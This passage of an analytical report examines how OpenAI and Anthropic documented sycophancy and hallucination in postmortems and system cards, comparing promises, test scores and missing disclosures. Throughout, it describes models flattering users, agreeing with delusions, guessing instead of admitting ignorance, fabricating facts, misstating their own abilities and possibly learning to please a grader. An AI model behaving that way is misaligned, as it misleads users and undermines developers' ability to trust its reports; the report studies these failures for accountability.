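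On balance, the Times account is better evidence that someone identified sycophancy before release, because several insiders described the channel and OpenAI had an interest in presenting the warning as vague. OpenAI's account is probably better on the training changes. The Times's explanation, that the company gave too much weight to exchanges users liked, is simpler than OpenAI's but compatible with it. The Decoder later repeated that management had overridden an internal warning, but it was relaying the Times and isn't a second source.

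### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

OpenAI made about a dozen promises in the two posts. The table compares the main ones with what it and others have published since.

| Promise | Later public evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add sycophancy tests to the deployment process | OpenAI now reports changes in sycophancy between models | Apparently kept |
| Treat behavior problems as launch-blocking | OpenAI describes new blocking alignment tests in its card for GPT-6 Astra | Uncheckable for sycophancy |
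| Give spot checks more weight in launch decisions | None | Uncheckable |
| Run an opt-in "alpha" test in some cases | OpenAI's release notes mention none | Uncheckable |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | New mental-health evaluation; nothing on A/B tests | Partly kept |
| Give long-term user satisfaction more weight | None on how OpenAI weighs feedback | Uncheckable |
| Announce updates, even subtle ones | Many entries in the release notes, with gaps | Partly kept |
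| Explain the known limitations of updates | Present for two releases in June 2025, absent for six later updates | Mostly not kept in the release notes |
| Let users choose among personalities | Users can choose a style and adjust its warmth | Kept |
| Explore broader public feedback on default behavior | OpenAI used public input to revise the Model Spec in September 2025 | Kept, with unknown effect on the models |

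OpenAI's promise to explain known limitations when announcing an update is the easiest to check. It kept the promise at first. In June 2025 it warned that a voice update might slightly reduce audio quality and that the voice mode still occasionally produced sounds like advertisements or background music. Three days later it listed limitations for its o3-pro model, although these were only missing product features. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it announced six updates to the behavior or style of its everyday chat models. Its release notes don't include a list of known limitations for any of them, though other documents may.

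OpenAI's record on announcing updates is better. The notes since 2025 often identify a specific change, such as fewer teasing phrases at the end of answers. But in June 2025 the company announced that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini it had deployed less than a week earlier, and the release notes have no entry for the deployment. In February 2026 it disclosed that it had unintentionally shortened one model's extended thinking time in January. Disclosing the error was good practice, but by then it had affected people for weeks.

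The o4-mini case is also slightly encouraging. OpenAI withdrew that version because its automated monitoring had detected more content flags, so it didn't need a public outcry to act. But the version had already been released, and OpenAI did not connect the flags with sycophancy.

The promise to block launches matters most for judging effort, but outsiders can hardly check it. Release notes list only models that shipped, so they wouldn't show whether sycophancy had delayed one. Other promises are worded so loosely that OpenAI could hardly break them. It planned an alpha phase only "in some cases", and it promised to value spot checks more without saying what that would mean when testers and users disagree.

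Some evidence suggests that engagement remained an important goal. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley warned staff of severe competitive pressure and linked to a memo that set a target of increasing daily active users 5 percent by the end of the year. He said the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A company can pursue growth and reduce flattery at the same time, but the target gave OpenAI a reason to favor engagement over reducing flattery, the same trade-off it had got wrong in April.

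### What the posts leave out

In its two posts, OpenAI didn't say how many people worked on sycophancy, how much computing power they had or when they started. It described the A/B test group only as a small number of users, and didn't say how long the test ran or by how much users preferred the update. It didn't say how many experts tested the model or how many had doubts. It also left out who approved the launch, how much weight the new reward signal had, and how often the model flattered users before and after the update.

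Some of these omissions are understandable. Reward weights may be proprietary, and a company has good reasons not to name the employee who made a bad decision. But publishing each version's sycophancy rate and the number of testers would have revealed few secrets. OpenAI has disclosed staffing figures elsewhere. According to Digital Trends, it said it worked with 170 mental-health professionals in 2025 and later consulted more than 80 licensed experts. Those figures cover its work on users in distress, of which sycophancy is only a part, and they omit the hours each person contributed.

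Anthropic's engineering postmortems contain more numbers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces worse answers from Anthropic's Claude models to three infrastructure bugs. One bug sent 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers when it began on August 5, and 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message misdirected. The postmortem dates the fixes for each bug and includes code for the most complicated one.

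These numbers measure how many people the fault reached, so they are weak evidence of how much work went into fixing it. Anthropic gave no staff hours or costs. The closest thing to a headcount is the acknowledgments, which list six colleagues by name and "many others". Sycophancy is also harder to describe precisely than an infrastructure bug such as a misrouted request, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a reply is flattering or just kind.

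Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, is a closer comparison, because two of the three causes were deliberate product decisions. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. Its own tests had shown only slightly worse results, but users complained, and it reversed the decision on April 7. On April 16, after several weeks of internal testing found no problem, it added an instruction to the system prompt telling the model to keep its answers short. Engineers later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop with the instruction in place, and Anthropic withdrew it on April 20.

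This postmortem gives a better idea of the work involved. Readers learn roughly how long the testing lasted, which method found the fault, and that the third problem, a bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning, took over a week to trace. They still don't learn how many people worked on any of it or which test showed the drop.

Readers can also partly check Anthropic's promises by comparing its two postmortems. In September 2025, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had missed the problems users were reporting, and said it had developed more sensitive evaluations. In April 2026, it reported that its evaluations had again failed at first to reproduce users' complaints. The earlier faults were in the systems that run the models and the later ones were in Claude Code, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its promise. But the improvements evidently didn't extend to Claude Code.

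OpenAI has since published a more quantitative account of another behavior it trained in by accident, its models' frequent mentions of goblins. *Where the goblins came from* charts how often goblins and gremlins appeared in real use from model to model. OpenAI published no such chart for sycophancy in 2025, although flattery is harder to count. To fix the goblin problem, OpenAI removed a reward signal that favored the creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. Goblins still became more common again in GPT-5.5 because OpenAI had started training that model before it found the cause. A failure may therefore persist into the next model because of the training schedule, rather than because the developer neglected it or found it hard to fix.

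## Following sycophancy through later system cards

The 2025 rollback returned users to an earlier GPT-4o but did not make that model less sycophantic. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a more ambitious attempt. OpenAI had trained the new model against sycophancy, and it published scores from before and after.

### Training GPT-5 against flattery

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI wrote that editing the system prompt, as it had done in April, changes a model's answers less than post-training does. For GPT-5, it therefore changed the training. It took conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal, presumably giving less sycophantic responses a higher reward.

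A signal like this won't stop training from favoring flattery if its weight is too small. In the invented example about the GPT-4o update, the flattering reply scored 0.63 and the frank one 0.56. Suppose a grader gives the flattering reply 0.8 for sycophancy and the frank one 0.1, and the developer subtracts a fraction of that score from each total. With a fraction of 0.2, the frank reply wins by 0.54 to 0.47. With a fraction of 0.05, the flattering reply still wins. A developer using either fraction could truthfully write that it had used sycophancy scores as a reward signal. OpenAI's section on sycophancy doesn't give the weight.

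The results suggest that the weight was large enough to matter. OpenAI tested the models offline on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. The fast model that answers most questions, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, scored 0.040. These are falls of 64 and 72 percent. (OpenAI's text gives the first two scores in the wrong order, but its table has them right.)

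OpenAI also measured sycophancy online, in a random sample of responses from early A/B tests. Compared with the most recent GPT-4o, gpt-5-main was sycophantic 69 percent less often with free users and 75 percent less often with paid users. The online result strengthens the offline evidence, because a model can do well on a fixed set of prompts and still flatter real users.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not with the more sycophantic update it withdrew in April, so the reported improvement doesn't include the gain from undoing that update. But the card gives no proper sycophancy baseline for gpt-5-thinking. Elsewhere it compares that model with its predecessor, o3, but it includes no sycophancy score for o3. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI's reasoning models became less sycophantic or were already less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

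### What OpenAI left out of its sycophancy results

OpenAI devoted only a few paragraphs and one table to sycophancy. They include no rubric, sample size, description of the grader or absolute online rate.

Without the rubric, a reader doesn't know what OpenAI counted as sycophancy. Praising a terrible business plan and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects are both sycophantic, but reasonable graders could disagree about a warm reply to someone who has just lost a job. A strict rubric and a lenient one could give very different scores for the same responses.

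The missing absolute rate matters as much, because a 69 percent fall could take sycophancy from 30 percent of responses to about 9 percent, or from 1 percent to about 0.3 percent. Stopping at 9 percent would leave a serious problem unsolved, but at 0.3 percent a developer might reasonably give further work a low priority.

OpenAI called these percentages preliminary, and their precision depends on the sample size. Suppose GPT-4o was sycophantic in 5 percent of responses, and OpenAI sampled 1,000 responses from each model. A measured fall of 69 percent would then be compatible with a true fall of anywhere from about 46 to 82 percent. The improvement would be real, but the difference between free and paid users could easily be noise. The offline gap between 0.052 and 0.040 could also be noise. If those scores are shares of sycophantic responses, which OpenAI doesn't specify, distinguishing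 them reliably would take roughly 2,300 responses per model.

OpenAI gave more detail about other failures in the same card. For hallucination, it checked its automated grader against human judgments and published the exact grading prompts for one set of tests. For deception, it described three kinds of impossible or incomplete tasks it used in training, such as requests about an image that wasn't there. It could probably have described its sycophancy work in similar detail without revealing much to competitors.

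Readers also don't learn whether the tests were independent of the training. If OpenAI used the same grader for both, a lower score may partly mean that the model had learned what the grader scores highly. The A/B test's new conversations help, but they wouldn't fix this problem if the test relied on the same grader. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, warned about this kind of overlap in two tests of hidden malicious instructions. Those tests used data from the same pool as the training, so they couldn't show how the model would handle new attacks.

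Even with these gaps, the GPT-5 results are fairly good evidence of targeted work. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic, at least among models from 2024 and earlier. If that pattern still held in 2025, general progress would have made GPT-5 more sycophantic, so something else must have reduced its sycophancy. The most likely cause is the training OpenAI described. The results don't show how much work that training took, since Chen and colleagues' agents made large gains on narrow tests with very few resources.

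OpenAI published the GPT-5 card 14 weeks after admitting that it had no pre-release test for sycophancy. By then it had an offline test, an online measurement and a training signal. Some of this work may have begun before the rollback, but a company that could do it this quickly had no great technical obstacle to testing GPT-4o in April, which supports the view that the test was missing because of neglect.

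### The cards after GPT-5

OpenAI ended its discussion of the results by saying it planned to keep working on sycophancy. Its later system cards contain little that would let a reader check whether it did.

The first follow-up, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), compares the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model with an October 3 update. OpenAI reran a hallucination test for the addendum but published no sycophancy score. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) introduced GPT-5.1 Instant as "more conversational" than the earlier chat model. It gives no sycophancy score either, though one would have been especially useful because a friendlier style could easily bring some flattery back. The text of OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) also lacks a score, even though OpenAI had again changed the model's manner, this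 time to reduce unnecessary caveats.

OpenAI released several more models that spring and summer and documented them in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In August it updated the models in ChatGPT and published a separate card, *GPT-5.6* (2026). The table also includes results for emotional reliance, the closest thing to sycophancy that OpenAI has tested regularly since.

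| Card | Sycophancy result | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Offline scores and change in online rate, both against the latest GPT-4o | Research under way |
| GPT-5 update, October 2025 | None | New test; updated model scores 0.976 |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | None | Instant model scores 0.945 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | None in the text or table titles | Better than GPT-5.1 |
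| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | None in the text or table titles | New test with simulated users |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | None in the sections on model behavior | Better than earlier models |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | None among the content, health and hallucination tests | Simulated users |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | None in the text or table titles | No significant change from GPT-5.3 Instant |
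| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | No heading in the contents list | Contents list includes the mental-health simulations |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | None | Main model scores 0.961 with simulated users |

The entries for GPT-5.5 and the July version of GPT-5.6 are the least certain, because both cards have sections on misaligned behavior in ChatGPT conversations that could include a sycophancy figure under another name. The evidence is firmer for the everyday chat models, such as GPT-5.1 Instant and the August update, where flattery probably matters most.

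OpenAI often explains why it has stopped reporting a test. In the GPT-5.4 card, it wrote that it had replaced its old jailbreak benchmark with a harder one, and that it would drop two tests of how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning until it had fixed problems with their grading. OpenAI said it removed two image tests from the GPT-5.5 card because other evaluations covered the same harms. In August 2026, it noted that it had retired two simulated hacking scenarios that had become too easy. The cards for its everyday chat models include no such note about sycophancy, though OpenAI may well have kept testing for it without publishing the results.

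OpenAI probably had suitable methods for reporting an absolute rate of sycophancy. In the GPT-5.2 card, it reported such a rate for deception, which occurred in 1.6 percent of GPT-5.2 Thinking's real traffic. By July 2026 it could also forecast such rates before a release by taking past ChatGPT conversations, having the new model rewrite the last response, and labeling the results automatically. With this method, OpenAI estimated that graders would find about 8.6 violations of its harassment policy in every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol. Doing the same for sycophancy would mainly require a grader, and OpenAI had one in 2025.

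### Why emotional reliance is not a replacement

OpenAI's emotional-reliance score, which appeared two months after its sycophancy score disappeared, measures a different problem. OpenAI defined the new test as checking for disallowed content related to unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. A chatbot can praise a hopeless business plan without encouraging attachment. It can also encourage a lonely user to rely on it while disagreeing with much of what he says.

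OpenAI has treated sycophancy and emotional reliance as separate from the start. The GPT-5 card reports sycophancy results, then describes emotional dependency as a related concern that OpenAI was still learning to measure. The GPT-5.1 card says OpenAI "expanded" its baseline safety evaluations to include emotional reliance and mental health. None of the cards for OpenAI's everyday chat models describes either of these newer tests as a substitute for the sycophancy test.

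The scores also suggest that sycophancy and emotional reliance are different problems. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o by OpenAI's measure, but the version of the default model from one week after launch scored only 0.507 on emotional reliance, so it failed about half of the cases. The earlier sycophancy result did not reveal this weakness. OpenAI deliberately built the emotional reliance test from conversations that its models handled badly, so this is not a typical failure rate.

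The mental-health test that OpenAI introduced at the same time is closer to sycophancy in that it covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and agreeing with a delusion is probably the most dangerous kind of sycophancy. The August model scored 0.273 on this test and the October model scored 0.926. That is a large improvement, but the test doesn't cover flattery of ordinary users.

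OpenAI has published much more about its work on emotional reliance than about its work on sycophancy. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company's work with mental-health experts reduced undesirable responses by 65 to 80 percent. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI built a harder test in which simulated users hold long conversations that change with the model's answers. This work aimed to get the models to recognize distress, calm the conversation and direct people to professional care. It can count as effort on sycophancy only if OpenAI shows that it also reduced flattery.

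The tests that OpenAI did repeat show what readers miss without sycophancy results. Between the October update and GPT-5.1 Instant, the emotional-reliance score fell from 0.986 to 0.945, so the failure rate on these hard cases rose from 1.4 to 5.5 percent. OpenAI disclosed the decline, said that early online measurements also suggested one, with low confidence, and promised to investigate. A month later it reported that GPT-5.2 had improved on the test. Outsiders could therefore see both the decline and OpenAI's response, but the GPT-5.1 card would not have shown them whether sycophancy had also returned with the model's more conversational style.

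Comparing scores across cards is risky even when the test has the same name. The August 15 version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 on emotional reliance in the October addendum but 0.688 in the GPT-5.1 card two weeks later. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve. Both cards still show the October update cutting failures by about 95 percent, but we can see this only because OpenAI ran both versions of the model on both versions of the test. A new sycophancy score for a current model would mean little unless OpenAI also reran GPT-5 on the same test.

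In November 2025 Simon Willison, who had praised OpenAI's long postmortem, pointed to a familiar weakness in these tests. He found the GPT-5.1 card frustrating because it contained "vanishingly little detail" about what they measured, beyond category names such as "emotional reliance" (Willison, 2025).

### Over-correction at Anthropic

A model can also score low on sycophancy because it has become too negative. Suppose a test consists of 100 bad business plans, and a model passes whenever it criticizes one. A model that criticizes everything would get a perfect score but would be useless to someone with a good plan. A developer that cares about the failure, and not just the score, should therefore also test whether the model has become needlessly negative.

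Anthropic reported a side effect of this kind for Claude Sonnet 5, which improved on sycophancy but gave slightly more discouraging or moralizing replies. Anthropic could only report this mildly embarrassing result because it had looked for the opposite error, which suggests more careful work than an improved sycophancy score alone would. OpenAI reported no comparable check alongside its GPT-5 sycophancy results, although lower user ratings in the A/B tests might have alerted it if the model had become unpleasantly negative.

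When a sycophancy rate stops falling, the developer may have lost interest, or it may have found that reducing sycophancy further makes the model worse in other ways. Readers can't tell which from the sycophancy rate alone, but they can check the second explanation if the developer publishes the rates for both sides of the trade-off.

### Grading the record on sycophancy

OpenAI's GPT-5 card reaches the fourth of six rows on the scale of evidence introduced earlier, training aimed at the failure. It is a solid example because OpenAI described the mechanism and reported improvement both offline and with real users. It falls short of strong because the card omits the rubric, and training and testing may overlap.

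OpenAI does not reach the fifth row, a test that can block a launch. It promised to block launches over such behavior, but its section on sycophancy gives no pass mark. This matters because OpenAI has released a model that did worse than its predecessor on an important safety test for a related risk. In August 2026, the main new ChatGPT model scored 0.901 on the simulated self-harm test, down from 0.967 for the model it replaced, so the failure rate on these hard cases tripled. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant but released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in bad responses during online testing. That may have been the right decision, since the online testing checked for the harm itself, unlike the user ratings that misled the company in April 2025.

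OpenAI reported its sycophancy results without saying how many people worked on the problem or how much computing power the training used, so they add nothing to the sixth row, stated resources.

The evidence therefore supports a confident judgment only about 2025. OpenAI made a real effort to reduce sycophancy that summer, and by its own measure it succeeded. Sycophancy in GPT-4o was at least partly fixable, and OpenAI could probably have reduced it sooner. Its cards for everyday chat models since then provide no direct evidence, so users who find a current model sycophantic can't tell from them whether OpenAI stopped working on the problem, kept working and failed, or reduced it to a level it considers acceptable.

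Anthropic's statements about Sonnet 5 belong in the third row (the same test on several models), provided that both Sonnet 5 and the previous Sonnet took the same test. The report of over-correction makes them better evidence than that row usually provides. Anthropic's longer experience with sycophancy tests doesn't raise the grade, because it doesn't prove that Anthropic worked on a fix. Anthropic would move up a row if it described the training behind Sonnet 5's improvement as specifically as OpenAI did in its brief account for GPT-5.

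## Following hallucination through changing tests

OpenAI has kept reporting on hallucination since GPT-5, which it did not do for sycophancy, but its tests keep changing. Between April 2025 and September 2026, it moved from short factual questions to ordinary conversations, and then to conversations that earlier models had got wrong. It also changed what counts as a failure. Each card usually compares a new model with its predecessor on the same test, so the figures form separate pairs rather than a single series.

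### From short questions to real conversations

In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, OpenAI tested for hallucination with PersonQA and SimpleQA. Both use short factual questions to measure how often a model answers correctly and how often it gives a false answer. On PersonQA, o3 was right 59 percent of the time and hallucinated 33 percent of the time, compared with 47 and 16 percent for its predecessor, o1. The newer model therefore answered correctly more often but also hallucinated about twice as often. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false, and said the problem needed more research.

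OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing such a bad result. But the hallucination section of the GPT-5 card, published four months later, has no PersonQA score, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI had reversed the increase.

The GPT-5 card has three other tests. In the first, the model answered prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, with web browsing on, and an automated grader searched the web for errors in its answers. OpenAI reported both the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one major error. People who checked the grader's work agreed with it on 75 percent of claims, and OpenAI found that where they disagreed, the grader tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. Grading mistakes also matter less for comparing two models than for estimating one model's error rate, provided the mistakes don't favor either model.

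The second test used prompts from two public benchmarks, LongFact and FActScore, which ask for detailed answers about people, places and concepts. The grader, o3, listed the factual claims in each response, then checked them in batches of ten with a browser and marked each one true, false or unsure. It graded its own answers as well as GPT-5's. If models grade their own mistakes more leniently, the test would understate GPT-5's improvement over o3.

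The third test was SimpleQA again, without web access.

| Test | Web access | gpt-5-thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended prompts | With and without | Over 5 times fewer factual errors |
| Typical ChatGPT prompts | With | Share of wrong claims 65% lower; 78% fewer responses with a major error |
| SimpleQA | Without | Wrong answers down from 46% to 40% of questions, a 13% fall |

A developer would seem to have nearly solved the problem if it published only the first row, or to have made little progress if it published only the last. Browsing can't fully explain the difference, because the gain on open-ended prompts was just as large without it. The type of question probably matters more. A model writing a biography can leave out a birthplace it isn't sure of, but if a SimpleQA question asks for that birthplace, the model has to answer or decline.

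On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking seems to have rarely declined to answer. It was right on 55 percent of questions and wrong on 40 percent, which leaves about 5 percent unanswered. o3 was right on 54 percent and wrong on 46 percent, which leaves none. So most of the small drop in wrong answers came from declining more often rather than knowing more.

As with emotional reliance, scores change between cards. o3's SimpleQA hallucination rate was 51 percent in the original card, not 46, so comparing that figure with GPT-5's gives a fall of 22 percent instead of 13.

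Which earlier model a new one is compared with can matter just as much. According to the news site Aigazine, 1.1 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong in OpenAI's tests on typical prompts, compared with 1.5 percent for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Aigazine says GPT-5.2 cut hallucinations by roughly 30 to 40 percent, but part of that gain only made up for GPT-5.1 being worse than GPT-5. Measured from GPT-5, the share of wrong claims fell by about 27 percent. These figures are second-hand and rounded, but they are a reason to compare a new model with more than its immediate predecessor.

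### The GPT-5.5 puzzle

In April 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3 percent less often. It explained that GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per response.

The explanation works, as a simple formula shows. If each claim has a probability p of being wrong, and errors are independent, a response with n claims contains at least one error with probability

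1 − (1 − p)^n.

Taken literally, "23 percent more likely to be correct" means that at most about 81 percent of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, because a 23 percent increase from any higher rate would exceed 100 percent. If OpenAI instead meant 23 percent fewer wrong claims, and GPT-5.4 got, for example, 5 percent of its claims wrong, GPT-5.5 would get 3.85 percent wrong.

| Model | Claims per response | Wrong claims | Responses with an error | Average errors per response |
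|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 5% | 64.2% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5, same length | 20 | 3.85% | 54.4% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.5, more claims | 25 | 3.85% | 62.5% | 0.96 |

With the same number of claims, 15 percent fewer responses would contain an error. With 25 claims instead of 20, the improvement shrinks to about 3 percent. The exact increase in claims needed depends on the error rate. If GPT-5.4 had got 15 percent of its claims wrong, a rise from 20 claims to 22 would have been enough.

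Whether GPT-5.5 is better therefore depends on the user. In the example, a typical response contains about 24 correct claims instead of 19, and still about one error. The extra correct claims help someone who wants a broad overview and checks the important parts, but hardly help someone who pastes the whole answer into a report.

Each measure can also easily be improved without making a model more reliable. If a model makes 20 claims and one is wrong, adding five obvious truths lowers its rate of wrong claims from 5 to 4 percent. Halving the number of claims at the original accuracy lowers the share of responses with an error from 64 to 40 percent. A reader therefore needs both rates and the average number of claims, but OpenAI's text gives only the relative change in each rate. OpenAI clearly understands that length can inflate a score, because in the same card it published the average length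 of answers to its health tests and deducted points for long ones.

### Testing new models on old mistakes

In 2026, OpenAI tested its everyday ChatGPT models on three sets of difficult prompts. The sets contain conversations with many factual questions, conversations that users had flagged, and hard, high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. In May, OpenAI reported significant improvements for GPT-5.5 Instant on all three. According to The Verge (2026), OpenAI said the model made 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on the high-stakes prompts and 37.3 percent fewer inaccurate claims in the flagged conversations.

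In August, OpenAI described the same three sets again and found that GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60 percent lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on each. These two cards are the closest thing to a continuous series. If the prompts and grading stayed the same, 100 wrong claims on high-stakes prompts would have fallen to about 48 in May and 19 in August. This estimate is rough because OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice between the cards and doesn't specify whether the 60 percent refers to claims or responses.

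The August results also contain a small clue about effort. OpenAI wrote in July that larger models tend to be more factual, so some of Sol's improvement may come from its size. Luna, a smaller model released with Sol, cut errors by only about 30 percent on two of the sets, but by more than 60 percent on the medical, legal and financial questions. Luna matched Sol only on those questions, where mistakes are most dangerous, so OpenAI probably aimed some training at those subjects, though Luna may also just be more cautious about them.

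In the July card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI changed how it measured hallucination in its most capable models. It stopped reporting the share of wrong claims in flagged conversations and instead reported how often the model made any error and how often it repeated the specific error that a user had flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol made "slightly fewer" errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated flagged ones significantly less often. In September, OpenAI used the same two measures for GPT-6 Astra. It wrote that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat flagged ones, especially when it had little time to reason. Later that month, it reported similar gains for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

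Measuring repeated errors is sensible, since users reasonably expect a company to fix mistakes they have reported. But the comparison can favor the new model. Suppose two models are equally accurate overall but make different mistakes, and all the flagged errors come from the older one. When both are rerun on those conversations, the older model might repeat 60 percent of the errors and the newer one might make 30 percent of them. The newer model would look twice as reliable only because the test consists of the older model's errors. OpenAI says the conversations came from users of "prior models" but doesn't specify which. In the Astra card, it warns that older models should be expected to do badly on a set of jailbreak prompts because the prompts were designed to defeat them, but it gives no such warning about the flagged conversations.

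Results are less favorable in tests on more typical conversations. OpenAI also had a model label different kinds of deceptive behavior in ordinary ChatGPT use, including "fabricated facts". In April, GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI thought that removing personal details from the conversations might have caused false alarms, and promised to investigate. In July, it reported another increase for GPT-5.6 Sol, but played it down because the rate was very low and the labeling model was known to be imprecise in this category. Both explanations are plausible, but after two apparent increases in a row, OpenAI could show with little effort that it takes the result seriously by improving the labeling model.

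### Astra's disputed hallucination rate

The most widely noticed hallucination figure of 2026 probably doesn't measure factual errors. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement to track what she called Astra's hallucination rate. The published figure was 4.2 percent on the afternoon of September 3, 2 percent by early evening, and 4.2 percent again the next day. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2 to 9.4 percent and back.

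OpenAI's own announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the figure under "internal hallucination benchmark" in a table of alignment results. Nearby, OpenAI describes a "capability-hallucination" test of misleading claims that a model makes about its own abilities, and says Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent them. This is very likely the same test, since 12.2 divided by 4.2 is 2.9. A chatbot that falsely claims it can set an alarm would fail this test, but one that invents a court case might still pass.

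OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version and test setup, and that it had made changes to give its best estimate of performance. That explanation is reasonable for a coding score of 58 percent, but a few points is about as large as a score of 4.2 percent. The revision also moved Astra's rate from 66 percent below Sol's to 79 percent below it. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card has "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. With 200 items, a score of 4.2 percent would be compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 8 percent.

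The GPT-5 card has the opposite problem with labels, because OpenAI put a relevant test under another heading. The section on deception includes, alongside tests of false claims about completed work, results on AbstentionBench, a public set of questions that a model should decline to answer because they are ambiguous or unanswerable. gpt-5-thinking recognized 53 percent of these cases and o3 recognized 44 percent. A reader who looked only at the hallucination section would miss that gpt-5-thinking still answered nearly half of the questions it should have declined.

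### Do common tests reward guessing?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, examines why models answer when they should decline. One part of the argument covers the initial training on text, and the other covers what comes after.

In the first part, Kalai and colleagues show that producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out. If a person's birthday appears only once in the training text, the model has little chance of learning it reliably. They calculate that if 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this initial training. The result suggests that hallucination is hard to fix in models that always answer. But a model can avoid hallucinating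 by saying "I don't know", so they reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable.

The second part explains why post-training doesn't teach models to admit ignorance more often. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that is only 10 percent sure therefore gains on average by guessing. In a post on the research quoted by Futurism, OpenAI wrote that most evaluations score models in a way that "encourages guessing rather than honesty about uncertainty".

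Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The deduction is one point at a threshold of 50 percent and three points at 75 percent. Guessing then raises the model's expected score only when its confidence is above the threshold.

The SimpleQA results in the GPT-5 card show how much this would matter. The table counts every question that a model got neither right nor wrong as declined. It applies the penalties afterwards, and the models answered without being told about them.

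| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, no penalty | Score, 1-point penalty | Score, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 | 55 | 15 | −65 |

On a conventional leaderboard, o4-mini ranks above gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting even one twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order. With a three-point deduction, gpt-5-thinking-mini also ranks above a related model that answers many more questions correctly.

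Judging by the table, OpenAI found a way to make gpt-5-thinking-mini decline about half of the questions while losing only two points of accuracy. For at least this model, that contradicts Futurism, which concluded from OpenAI's post that the company, unlike Anthropic, had not trained its models to admit when they don't know something.

Some critics doubt that better scoring would solve the problem. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in The Conversation that users would soon abandon a chatbot that declined perhaps 30 percent of their questions, and that estimating uncertainty properly takes extra computing power. If he is right, hallucination persists partly because users wouldn't accept the fix. OpenAI also chooses its own reward signals, so it could penalize wrong answers in training even though it doesn't control public leaderboards. Blaming the whole industry's tests is convenient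 for a company whose own models hallucinate, but the explanation could still be right.

The paper makes it harder to separate neglect from intractability. Missing knowledge is a hard problem, since no model should be expected to remember every birthday, but guessing is at least partly a result of what developers choose to reward. If a developer knows how to make a model decline to answer but doesn't do it for fear of losing users or benchmark points, it is giving hallucination less weight than popularity. Under this report's definition of effort, that is closer to neglect, even if many people are working on the problem.

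### Anthropic and outside tests

Anthropic groups hallucination with honesty. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card for the spring 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic treats reducing hallucination as a core aim of training. It tests separately for factual hallucinations and for input hallucinations, which are false statements about material the model was supposedly given, such as a missing attachment. It also tests whether a model accepts a false premise. For example, if a user asks why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity, the model should point out that he won it mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect.

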